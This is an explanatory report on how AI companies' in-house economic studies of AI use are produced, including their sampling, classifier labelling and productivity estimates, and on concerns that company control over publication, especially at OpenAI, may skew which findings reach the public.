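# Independence and credibility of AI companies' in-house economic research

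## What the companies publish and how the figures are made

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all employ or direct economists who study how AI affects work and growth. Anthropic describes the aim of its studies as "producing reliable data to guide policy". The companies' research relies mainly on usage data, which are their own records of what people ask their chatbots and of the requests that other firms' software sends to their models. Outsiders cannot see most of these records, and official statistics contain nothing like them, so the studies are valuable but hard to check. Each company also sells the product whose use it is measuring.

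The credibility of the results depends partly on whom the researchers answer to. It also depends a good deal on method, including which conversations are sampled and how software classifies a chat about, say, an unpaid bill to produce a statistic about an occupation.

### The main publications

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the oldest of the four series, the Economic Index, which starts with data from January 2025. For the fourth edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from consumer accounts and 1 million transcripts from its API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude, all from one week in November 2025. The ten most common work tasks made up 24% of the consumer conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. The fifth edition followed in March 2026 with another million conversations. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, its main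 finding was that people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often than newcomers. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic added a survey of about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

OpenAI's economists, with David Deming of Harvard, released *How People Use ChatGPT* as a working paper in September 2025. Tech Digest reported that it covered 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, though a later academic comparison puts the number at about 1 million. Seeking information, practical guidance and writing accounted for 77% of use, and only about 30% of consumer use was for work. OpenAI now continues the series on a data hub called Signals, where *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*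 (2026), the company says that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks than before.

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, in *Working with AI* (2025). They found that people used it most, and most successfully, for gathering, producing and passing on information. The team revised the paper in October 2026, but the conversations date from January to September 2024, a long time ago for this subject.

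Google was the last to publish and used the largest sample. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,653,926 interactions from two weeks in April 2026. They found some AI use in 68% of occupations, which together cover 88% of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, AI was used for only 21% of tasks.

### From a conversation to a statistic

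Suppose a bookkeeper at a dental practice asks a chatbot to write a letter to a patient who owes $640. She pastes in the patient's name and address, reads the draft, and asks for a less stern version.

Up to the fifth edition of its report, Anthropic sampled conversations from a single week, so those on any other day could not be counted. It now samples every day. A short sampling window can skew the results. In Anthropic's daily data, questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Google's whole sample comes from 6 to 19 April. Iscenko and colleagues report that people bring finance, legal and government matters to AI far more than the time they spend on them would predict, but this may be partly because the sample was taken around the tax deadline.

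OpenAI's Signals data exclude people whose employer pays for a business plan, along with all use of the company's coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understate business use. Google leaves out its office software and cannot see the content of paid API requests. These omissions are likely to make automation look less common than it is. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, three-quarters of API traffic counted as automation, compared with less than half of consumer conversations. Google's economists find that attempts to automate a task from end to end make up less than 10% of conversations in non-routine cognitive work, but their sample lacks the traffic where one would most expect automation. They list this gap first among their limitations.

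Google first filters personal details, including health and financial information, out of each conversation. Its Gemini model then summarises the conversation, and the system discards the original text. Later, the system groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with fewer than 10 users. Anthropic ignores any task with fewer than 15 observations. These minimums protect people's privacy, but they also remove rarer kinds of work from the results.

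A classifier, an AI model, reads each conversation or its summary and assigns it a category. One label records whether the conversation is for work. If the bookkeeper had not mentioned the practice, the classifier might have labelled her letter as a private dispute over money. Work accounted for 46% of consumer conversations with Claude, about 30% of those with ChatGPT, and 14% of Google's sample, which includes an AI search service. Some of the variation comes from different users and products and some from different definitions, but the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

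Another label, which Anthropic uses, sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Our bookkeeper could be counted either way. Anthropic files "task iteration" under augmentation and "feedback loops" under automation, and its own example of a feedback loop is a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it more casual. Between August and November 2025, the automated share of consumer conversations fell from 49% to 45%, and augmentation again became the larger category. Over the same months, Anthropic switched the labelling model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The company says such switches tend to have modest effects, but even a modest effect could account for a four-point change.

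Classifiers also make obvious mistakes. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in workplaces, sorts users' job titles by seniority, and 2% of the entries under "student, trainee or intern" are assistant professors.

### Matching the work to an occupation

The company must next match the letter to an occupation. All four companies use O*NET, the US government's database of more than 900 occupations and the tasks each involves. To compile it, the government surveys workers, who rate the importance of each task already listed for their occupation and can add new ones. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI match conversations to O*NET. The table below follows that comparison and adds Google, based on Google's own report. An "intermediate work activity" is an O*NET category that is broader than a task and that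 many occupations can share.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate sample | 1 million conversations | 200,000 conversations | 1 million conversations | 14.7 million interactions |
| Model that does the matching | Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Gemini |
| What it matches to | O*NET tasks, through a three-level hierarchy built by Anthropic | Best-fitting intermediate work activity | Best-fitting intermediate work activity | Official occupation codes, then O*NET tasks, for clusters of conversations |
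| What the company reports | Tasks and occupations | Activities, then a score per occupation | Broader groups of activities, and 24 categories of its own | Occupations and tasks |

Matching a conversation to a more specific category makes the model's label less certain. The bookkeeper's debt letter fits a task that O*NET lists under bill and account collectors, so her conversation may well raise Anthropic's figure for an occupation that isn't hers. At the level Microsoft and OpenAI use, the letter would fall under a general activity involving correspondence or accounts, which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Microsoft also labels each conversation twice, once for what the user is trying to do and once for what the chatbot does.

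Each company matches conversations to tasks, usually without knowing what the user does for a living. For example, teaching and library work was the second-largest occupational group in Anthropic's consumer data, at 15% of conversations. Most of that was help with coursework, so much of the apparent AI use in the teaching professions is students doing homework. Google avoids this problem by matching only work conversations to O*NET.

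Cai and colleagues criticize the O*NET database because many of its tasks combine several activities in one sentence, which often makes it unclear which part of a task the AI helped with.

### Adding up

There are two common ways to turn matched conversations into a figure for an occupation. One is to calculate the occupation's share of all conversations, which depends on which conversations are counted in the total. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares ChatGPT use with job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The researchers aimed to sample 5,556 conversations a month for 18 months, or about 100,000. They then removed schoolwork, unclear cases and anything that matched no Upwork task, which left 36,896. Every percentage for ChatGPT is a share of those remaining conversations.

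The other is depth, the proportion of an occupation's tasks that show up in the data. If O*NET lists 20 tasks for an occupation and five of them have enough matching conversations, its depth is 25%. The threshold for "enough" is a choice, and if it is a fixed number of conversations, a bigger sample will push more tasks over it even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

Depth is one version of what economists call AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already being used to do. Researchers measure exposure in quite different ways. Theoretical exposure comes from grading task descriptions, without usage data. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) classifies a task as directly exposed if a current AI agent could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, exposed in a weaker sense if that would need extra software, and otherwise not exposed. Anthropic's "observed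 exposure" is the share of an occupation's tasks that already appear in Claude conversations. In its survey, Anthropic also asked people how much of their work AI could do, and the answers were above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure. Microsoft's "AI applicability score" draws on how often people use AI for an activity and how often that use succeeds.

Anthropic's productivity estimate depends heavily on how common a task must be to count. For each task, Anthropic takes the logarithm of the ratio between the time a person would need alone and the time needed with Claude. It weights the result by the task's share of wages and sums over the economy. Claude estimates both times, putting the average consumer conversation at 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude. Including only tasks that occur at least 200 times in the million conversations gives 1.8 percentage points of extra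 US labour productivity growth a year for a decade, while lowering the cut-off to 15 gives about 5 points. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it chose the stricter cut-off because it reproduces the company's earlier estimate of 1.8. That is a reasonable way to keep the series consistent, but it means the new result is not independent evidence for the 1.8 figure.

The calculation also assumes that every task succeeded. To correct for this, Anthropic multiplied each time saving by the task's success rate, and the estimate fell to 1.2 points on consumer data and 1.0 on API data. Claude again judged success, rating 67% of consumer conversations and 49% of API transcripts as successful. The API transcripts are single exchanges cut out of what may be longer sessions, so the 49% figure is hard to interpret. For the consumer data, Anthropic checked Claude's labels against a human researcher's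 on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. For the API data, it used internal and synthetic examples. Anthropic says the resulting measures are directionally accurate but should not be taken as exact.

A model that makes an error may miss the same error when it grades the conversation. The transcript also doesn't show what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient paid a bill. Google's economists don't estimate success for roughly this reason. Anthropic does, and it published the corrections that lower its headline number. When it also assumed that the tasks AI speeds up least hold back the rest of a job, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points, even before allowing for failures.

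### Four grounds for trust

Readers can trust a study like this for four separate reasons. The researchers may be free to choose their questions and publish whatever they find. They may have no financial stake in the answer. The data may suit the conclusion, so that a claim about lost jobs, for instance, draws on employment records and not only on chat logs. Other people may be able to reproduce the result. Critics and defenders of company research often confuse these reasons, for example by assuming that a salary from OpenAI makes a sample unrepresentative, or that a careful method shows who approved the paper.

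*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), a second Microsoft study, used a classifier to sort 686,722 Copilot conversations from 2024 by purpose. It found that schooling was the main use in most countries. The data suit that conclusion fairly well, since the claim is only about early users of one chatbot. To test the classifier, Daepp and Slaughter had two people label 756 conversations without seeing its answers. The two people agreed with each other 69.8% of the time, and the classifier agreed with one of them 73.8% of the time. But nobody can repeat the study, because only Daepp and Slaughter had access to the conversations, and they deleted the underlying user data once the labelling was done.

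*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applies a method similar to Anthropic's to about 789,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, so outsiders can obtain the same records and repeat the analysis. It finds that 0.4% of occupations use AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, whereas Anthropic's researchers had estimated 4%. However, the WildChat conversations come from people who used a chatbot that researchers had set up to collect data, and these people may resemble the workforce even less than Claude's customers do.

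## Who decides what the companies publish

Checks on sampling and labelling only help with studies that a company has released. If the company withholds studies it dislikes, a careful reader could find nothing wrong with any published paper and still be misled about what the company's economists have learned.

### Publication selection

The argument for distrust has three premises: an AI company gains from some findings about jobs and growth and loses from others, it controls which findings are published, and it uses that control to favour the findings that help it. If all three are true, the published findings as a whole are skewed towards the company's interests, even when every individual paper is sound. Releasing some findings and withholding others according to what they show is called publication selection.

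Selective publication can distort the public's view of the research even when every study is honest. Suppose a company's economists finish 20 studies, 10 favourable to the company and 10 unfavourable, and the company releases all the favourable ones but only 2 of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees 12 studies, of which 10 (83%) are favourable, although the real proportion is half. If the company released 5 of the unfavourable studies, the favourable share would fall to 67%, and if it released 8, to 56%.

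If readers knew that a company published only one in five of its unfavourable studies, they could correct for this by counting each published one five times. But they can't work out that rate from the published studies. Another company that completed only 12 studies, 10 of them favourable, and published them all would have the same public record. Telling the two companies apart requires information about the unpublished studies, which usually only people who have worked at the companies can provide.

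The companies have a stake in the findings. A researcher who had worked at two leading AI labs told the journalist Jasmine Sun that some people there worry about job losses because they expect unrest, which is "bad for business", according to extracts in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026). The companies also control what gets published, because they employ the researchers and own the usage data. OpenAI reviews even outside partners' papers before publication.

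It is harder to establish whether the companies use this control to withhold bad news. Other industries give some reason to suspect that they do. The social scientist Kyle Saunders points out in *AI Politics 13* that drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that employees of Facebook and YouTube have alleged, or leaked evidence, that their employers kept research on harm to users private. Most of the public evidence on whether AI companies withhold economic research concerns OpenAI.

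### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI's economists once belonged to its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. OpenAI disbanded that team in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the economists moved elsewhere in the company. By late 2025, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, was reporting to Chris Lehane, the head of policy, according to Gizmodo.

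Lehane's work includes making the public case for AI. In April 2026, after someone firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Lehane told Fortune (2026) that the company's job was to explain to people why AI would be really good for them. That is normal for a policy chief to say, but it raises more concern when the chief economist reports to him.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing economic research with negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. The magazine cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. At least two members of the economics team had resigned, including Tom Cunningham, who had worked on OpenAI's research into how people use ChatGPT and left in September 2025.

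Cunningham explained himself in an internal farewell message, which news outlets have reported differently. In eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. In Gizmodo's version, the team was already more or less working as that arm. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* changes the phrase to "propaganda arm". These accusations differ because a team under pressure to advocate may still sometimes publish honest and unwelcome work, while a propaganda team wouldn't. eWeek's version, the mildest, is probably the safest to rely on because it is the one that quotes him.

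Soon after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to the problems AI causes as well as identify them. Taken alone, this is arguably what one would want from a company whose product may be causing the problems.

In response, OpenAI told WIRED that its economists still publish rigorous analysis that is useful for policy. That may well be right, but the complaint was about papers that never came out, and we can't judge those by the rigour of the published ones.

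Cunningham's resignation from OpenAI is not in doubt. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and his staff page there also lists his time at OpenAI. The claim that OpenAI grew more guarded comes from the anonymous sources. WIRED also got the wording of his message from them, not from Cunningham.

### The five projects

Sun's article, *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*, appeared in the New York Times on 30 April 2026. She writes in her *notes on AI, labor, and China* that it took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews. Several people told her, on condition of anonymity, that Lehane had killed or sidelined research projects on five subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between urban and rural use, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasting. Saunders notes that the sources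 for this claim are unnamed, while most people in the article speak under their own names.

Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." On Saunders's reading, Lehane didn't deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research a lower priority, and presented this as a preference about method. Sun's anonymous sources described a blunter rule, that the company would not "release something about a problem until we have a solution for it".

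His explanation fits some of the projects better than others. Forecasting the long-run effects of a technology this new is speculative, and Saunders grants that reasonable researchers might decline to do it. But counting how many women use ChatGPT, or how many people in rural counties do, is among the most applied kinds of usage research. Anthropic already publishes Claude usage per person for US states, so similar geographical work is feasible.

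The rule that Sun's sources described would cause publication selection even if nobody intended it. The company could publish good news at once but would have to hold bad news until it found a remedy, or indefinitely if there was none. Kwon's memo does not go this far, since a company could follow it and still publish a problem before it has a solution.

It also matters how far the projects got before they stopped, and the accounts are vague about this. Saunders writes that OpenAI began the gender study and then dropped it, and he takes Sun's reporting to suggest that the long-run forecasts existed and stayed internal. Nobody has said publicly what any of the five found. If Lehane ended a project before it had results, he can't have based the decision on its findings, though he may have guessed what they would be. That would leave a gap in the subjects covered, which readers can notice, unlike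 a missing result on a subject the company does cover.

Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, has made a related complaint under her own name. She told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which every worker is eventually automated, and look less closely at other effects, such as worse jobs or employers using AI as permission to restructure. At OpenAI, she pushed to share data on how people use ChatGPT, but she also had to explain to policymakers at a summit in India in February that such data gave only a partial picture. Watching a company redesign its workflow, she said, is how one learns that an outsourced worker is about to lose their job.

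It seems likely that OpenAI's policy leadership has influenced which economic research goes ahead. Two independent pieces of journalism, published some months apart, support this, and a senior executive seems to have accepted part of the account. However, WIRED's four sources and Sun's several may include some of the same people. How often this has happened is also unknown, so readers cannot correct the published record for this influence.

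### The companies' defence

In July 2026, Chatterji argued on Substack that publishing quickly lets policymakers and business leaders act "while the window for making decisions is still open". This is reasonable, since data in this field can be two years old before a paper is final. But publishing quickly doesn't stop a company from selecting favourable findings. And if OpenAI does delay bad news until it has a solution, Chatterji's argument counts against that practice.

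Anthropic defends its research by saying that it publishes unfavourable results. Jack Clark, who heads its internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, told the podcast Odd Lots in May 2026 that the company's research helps "produce better data for the world", including when the findings reflect badly on AI.

One good example is the correction for failed tasks in Anthropic's January 2026 report, which lowered the productivity estimate well below the original 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic called the earlier lack of such a correction "a salient critique" of its work. The same report contains a less noticed result about the quality of jobs. The economists used a model to predict how much schooling each work task requires, and got an average of 14.4 years for tasks that people bring to Claude, against 13.2 for tasks in the economy as a whole. If AI took over the tasks it already handles,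 the work left to people would on average be less skilled. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan itineraries but would still issue tickets and collect payments.

Anthropic also released an experiment on junior software engineers, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). According to Saunders, engineers who worked with AI were not much faster than the others and showed less understanding of the work in a quiz afterwards. This result is awkward for a company that earns much of its money from programmers. Saunders mentions another January paper, on users who let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it.

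These releases prove that Anthropic's publication rate for unfavourable studies is above zero, but not that it is close to 100%, since a company that released only 2 of 10 such studies could also cite those 2. Saunders adds that the results of an internal survey of Anthropic's employees were leaked in April 2026. He concludes only that, of the two companies, Anthropic is the one that will publish a finding that is bad for it, which doesn't settle which company is more credible overall.

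Bad news may not always hurt Anthropic, however. A warning that AI will take many jobs also implies that AI is very capable, and Anthropic sells AI. Saunders says more broadly that the company has built its brand partly on publishing bad results, which he calls a strategic posture.

The objection is stronger for some findings than for others. It applies fairly well to Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, because the results could appeal to investors. In the milder scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in the scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history, and Anthropic adds that society is far wealthier in those scenarios.

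It applies much less well to the productivity cut or the engineers' experiment. The cut means that the product achieves less than the company had estimated, and the experiment suggests that people learn less when they use it. Anthropic might still gain a reputation for candour from releasing these findings, but readers benefit whatever the motive, because a company earns that reputation by releasing unwelcome results. These two cases are better tests of a company's willingness to publish against its interests.

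How a company treats a correction after publishing it also matters. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that current models and usage could add 1.8 points to labour productivity growth, according to Zhao Ying's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"* (2026). That is the figure from before the correction. He may have been citing a newer calculation that gives the same number, but Zhao mentions no allowance for failed tasks.

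McCrory gave the audience bad news as well as good. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that he expects AI to widen inequality because the people adopting it tend to be better paid. He also said he wanted to help Anthropic understand the trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest in its decisions. This work is useful, but it means his team advises the company as well as reporting on its effects, and the advice need not become public.

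### Professors on leave

The companies have meanwhile been hiring economists with established reputations. Between May and July 2026, Google recruited Alex Imas from the University of Chicago, and Anthropic recruited Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. Korinek was already on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council by November 2025, when Frazier, Chandar and colleagues (2025) introduced him as a new member in *Scaling Laws*. More broadly, The Information counted at least 22 professors and researchers who had taken leave or stepped back from university posts for AI labs by early July.

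All three economists are on leave from their academic posts, which probably helps their independence somewhat, since they can risk a dispute with the company and still have a job to return to. Before they joined, all three had published work on the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI. Tiku suggests that the companies gain researchers who keep some of the authority of outside experts. Jones, for instance, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July, and Anthropic said he serves on it as an independent expert.

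Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation concerned with AI and workers, expects the new recruits to push the companies to release more data. But she worries that these three may no longer be able to speak freely in public. She told Tiku this would be a loss because few people know the subject deeply and are trusted by both the public and other experts. They could lose that freedom even if the companies published every study they finished.

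Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the effect starts before anyone is hired. He said most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic, and he believes this narrows what they study and recommend. Sun gave a similar account to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. A friend doing a computer science doctorate at Berkeley had told her that about half the friend's cohort were graduating early for jobs at AI labs and had chosen dissertation topics to suit those jobs. This is an anecdote about computer scientists, and economists may behave differently. Casper has vowed never to work for a big technology company, but would accept AI companies' money through a third party.

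Brad Carson makes the most direct allegation. He compares the new hires to someone who joins Exxon and hopes to write freely about climate change. He says former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry told them they could not publish. Carson is not an obvious enemy of the industry, since he chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic and employees of other AI companies support. If his account is accurate, these employers control publication in the way the argument for distrust assumes. But he would not name the companies, and a policy paper may contain only proposals and no findings.

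The companies' replies were general. Michael Appel, a Google spokesperson, said society needs more research and data so that decision makers can respond to what is happening. Kinder would presumably agree, since nobody in the dispute objects to more research, but Appel's statement does not specify who at Google can stop a paper.

The line between company economists and independent ones is not very sharp. On 13 July 2026 a group of economists released "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its four organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek, by then at Anthropic, and Cunningham, by then at METR (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). More than 200 people signed, including 16 Nobel laureates and, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, the chief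 economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies evidently let their economists warn the public about AI in general terms. Signing such a statement is much easier than publishing an unwelcome result from the company's own data, because the statement discloses nothing about the company's product.

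## What outside researchers can check

Outside researchers who suspect that a company has published its findings selectively or mislabelled its chats can test this only with what the company releases or with data from elsewhere. Companies may release totals in a report or tables that anyone can download, and some let approved researchers run projects on their records. Researchers would have the fullest access if they could read the conversations themselves.

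### Totals and tables

Outsiders who have only the published totals can do little more than check the arithmetic and compare reports. The bookkeeper's letter to her patient would be one of a million conversations behind Anthropic's totals, and no reader could tell which category it was in.

Outsiders can check more when a company publishes downloadable tables. Anthropic releases aggregated data from its Economic Index, and OpenAI regularly updates its Signals figures by region, age group and type of task. Researchers can use these tables to recalculate a headline figure or to reweight the shares to resemble the workforce, as Yin and Ogut have done. Outsiders can't find a classifier's mistakes, because the tables contain only its labels.

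### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside economists to produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI's effects on workers, firms and the wider economy. In its request for proposals, OpenAI offers each project a one-off grant of $25,000, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. A six-month project would receive about $70,000. OpenAI says it will not share conversations "under any circumstances", so an outside economist might be able to relate ChatGPT use to hiring but could not check whether a classifier had labelled the chats correctly.

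The researchers keep independence in study design and analysis, and they or their assistants must do the hands-on work. This is an advantage because a company employee who ran the analysis for them could make choices they never saw. But OpenAI selects proposals partly by their relevance to its team's priorities, and applicants must state in advance which analyses are out of scope. The researchers also share intermediate findings with the company and coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path".

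OpenAI gives four purposes for this review: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last is the vaguest. It could mean adding a paragraph on how the sample differs from the workforce, which would improve most papers, or holding back a paper on lost jobs until the company has a remedy to announce, as Sun's anonymous sources described. The request for proposals contains no deadline for the review and no rule for what happens if the two sides disagree. OpenAI calls these terms preliminary, so the signed agreements may be more precise.

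Each project must also produce at least one written output, but a memo counts. A researcher could apparently meet that requirement without publishing anything.

OpenAI named the first cohort on 5 August. It lists 14 projects by 19 researchers, including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, Zoe Cullen of Harvard and Edward Miguel of Berkeley, a long-standing advocate of research transparency. After four months, the company has posted no results on the cohort's page, but this means little because even the short projects can take six months.

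The list could still help readers detect selective publication, because it shows how many studies there were at the start. If only five of the 14 have led to papers by the end of 2027, journalists can ask the other nine teams why, although the non-disclosure agreements may limit what they can say. The call for proposals also invites work on who is not benefiting from AI, a subject close to the gender and rural gaps that OpenAI allegedly dropped from its own research.

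Academics worked under a similar arrangement when they studied the 2020 US election with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project as an independent observer. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous but described the academics' position as "independence by permission". The academics had final say over their papers, but Meta held the data and its employees handled the raw records, so the academics depended on the company to know what they could ask for. OpenAI also sets the limits of its outside researchers' independence, though its terms give them more of the hands-on work than Meta's did and apparently less control over publication.

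### Anthropic's pilot and Microsoft's fellows

Anthropic's programme gives outside researchers less control over the analysis but more control over the paper. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot with a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, such as whether a user was seeking guidance and of what type. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the totals and short descriptions of each category.

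Anthropic could review the partner groups' work on four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The agreements explicitly allow the groups to publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could interpret "confidential information" broadly, but these terms are still narrower than a right to ensure appropriate context.

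According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories it reviewed for each group, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also asked for some corrections to how the write-ups described its method. It then released the same outputs to the public, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

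In the Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved work that affects other people, is hard to undo or carries high stakes. They also report that 34% of all conversations contained no task to assess, so this consequential work makes up about 37% of the total. Anthropic, in its own announcement, put the share at "over half of Claude conversations", which seems to be an overstatement. Readers can check this using only the published totals.

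Outside researchers will find it much harder to check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations from WildChat, the public collection. Their labels matched Claude's 56% of the time at first. They then reworded the questions until all the labels matched, which is a sensible way to improve the questions but a weak test of how they will perform on 250,000 new conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. It removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected this kind of error.

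METR's study is the most directly relevant to the economic research. METR compared Claude's guesses about how long tasks would take without AI, which Anthropic's productivity estimate relies on, with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. According to Anthropic's summary of the early results, the two correlated. This correlation is encouraging, but the guesses could all be twice as long as the true times and still correlate with them, which would exaggerate the time saved.

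Anthropic also limited the pilot to groups it already knew and trusted, which is understandable for a first attempt but means that a harsh critic might not have got in. The pilot left out business accounts and the API, where Anthropic's own reports show the most automation, so outsiders still can't examine the usage that probably matters most for jobs.

Microsoft's programme seems to be more a research fellowship than a way to get access to the company's data. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* names 23 researchers who will study how leading adopters of AI are changing work. It mentions neither access to usage data nor any right for Microsoft to review the papers. Fellows who work with other data may be freer to publish than OpenAI's cohort, but they can't check Microsoft's figures on Copilot.

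### Conversations that outsiders can read

Someone has to read a conversation to find a mistake in how it was labelled. Researchers can do this without a company's permission if users make their chats public or donate them. Besides WildChat, the public collections include *ShareChat* (2025), which has 142,808 conversations that people shared openly from five chatbots.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, the replication based on WildChat, is the closest thing to an outside check on the companies' economic reports. Like Anthropic, it found that AI use is high in programming and finance and surprisingly low in legal services. All but one of OpenAI's highest-ranked work activities also appear in its top ten. It found more use than Anthropic did in protective services, which include police officers and guards. The researchers could trace this to requests for translation,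 but with only a table of occupations, they might have mistaken it for a surge in AI use among police.

The replication's estimate of how many occupations use AI for most of their tasks is a tenth of Anthropic's, and this gap is harder to interpret. The researchers matched chats to tasks by a different method, adjusted the threshold for a smaller dataset, and drew on different users, any of which could explain part of the gap. They also received a gift from OpenAI, which is less worrying because anyone can download the conversations and the code.

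WildChat users know that their chats will become public, which may change what they write. Donated conversations partly avoid this problem because they come from people's ordinary accounts and mostly predate the request to share them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. A script on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

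Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then applied OpenAI's and Anthropic's own categories to make their results comparable with the companies'. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work, so work made up roughly a fifth of use, compared with the roughly 30% OpenAI reports worldwide. However, the researchers recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks, and they expect these participants to be less likely than the general population to have salaried office jobs. The change over time is perhaps more informative because it depends less on who joined. The share of conversations in which people handed ChatGPT a task did not grow over three years.

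Donation also works on a larger scale. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million conversations from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared a year of ChatGPT use. Health was the most common subject, ahead of work. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 30% figure, which concerns the purpose of conversations rather than their subject. Rutgers has no chatbot to sell, which removes one reason to doubt its results. But it too publishes only totals, so other researchers can't check its labels, just as they can't check OpenAI's.

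### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, released in August 2026, combines seven existing collections, including WildChat. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review) that the Observatory covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who leads the project with Shayne Longpre, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports.

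In its best-known result, the Observatory applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related chats to its own collection, and the method removed 48% of the conversations. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest of recent research, health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the omitted chats, compared with 31.2% under Anthropic's method. For sexual content, the figures were 16.7% and 2.4%.

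An economic index has a good reason to leave such chats out. Someone who asks how to get over a divorce isn't doing a work task, and matching the conversation to an occupation would make the index worse. The size of the cut is also unsurprising. The Open Source Economic Index discarded 53% of its English-language chats as irrelevant to work, and Anthropic itself classifies more than half of its consumer conversations as personal or coursework. The 48% therefore reflects the scope of the index rather than an error. MINT Research notes that Anthropic made a similar point to Guo, saying that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions.

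The criticism is fairer when people cite the index as a picture of AI use in general. It can also be made on economic grounds. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that economists count the time people spend producing things for their own household as economic activity, even though GDP leaves it out. Someone who uses a chatbot to fill in their own tax return may save an accountant's fee, but a work filter could discard the conversation.

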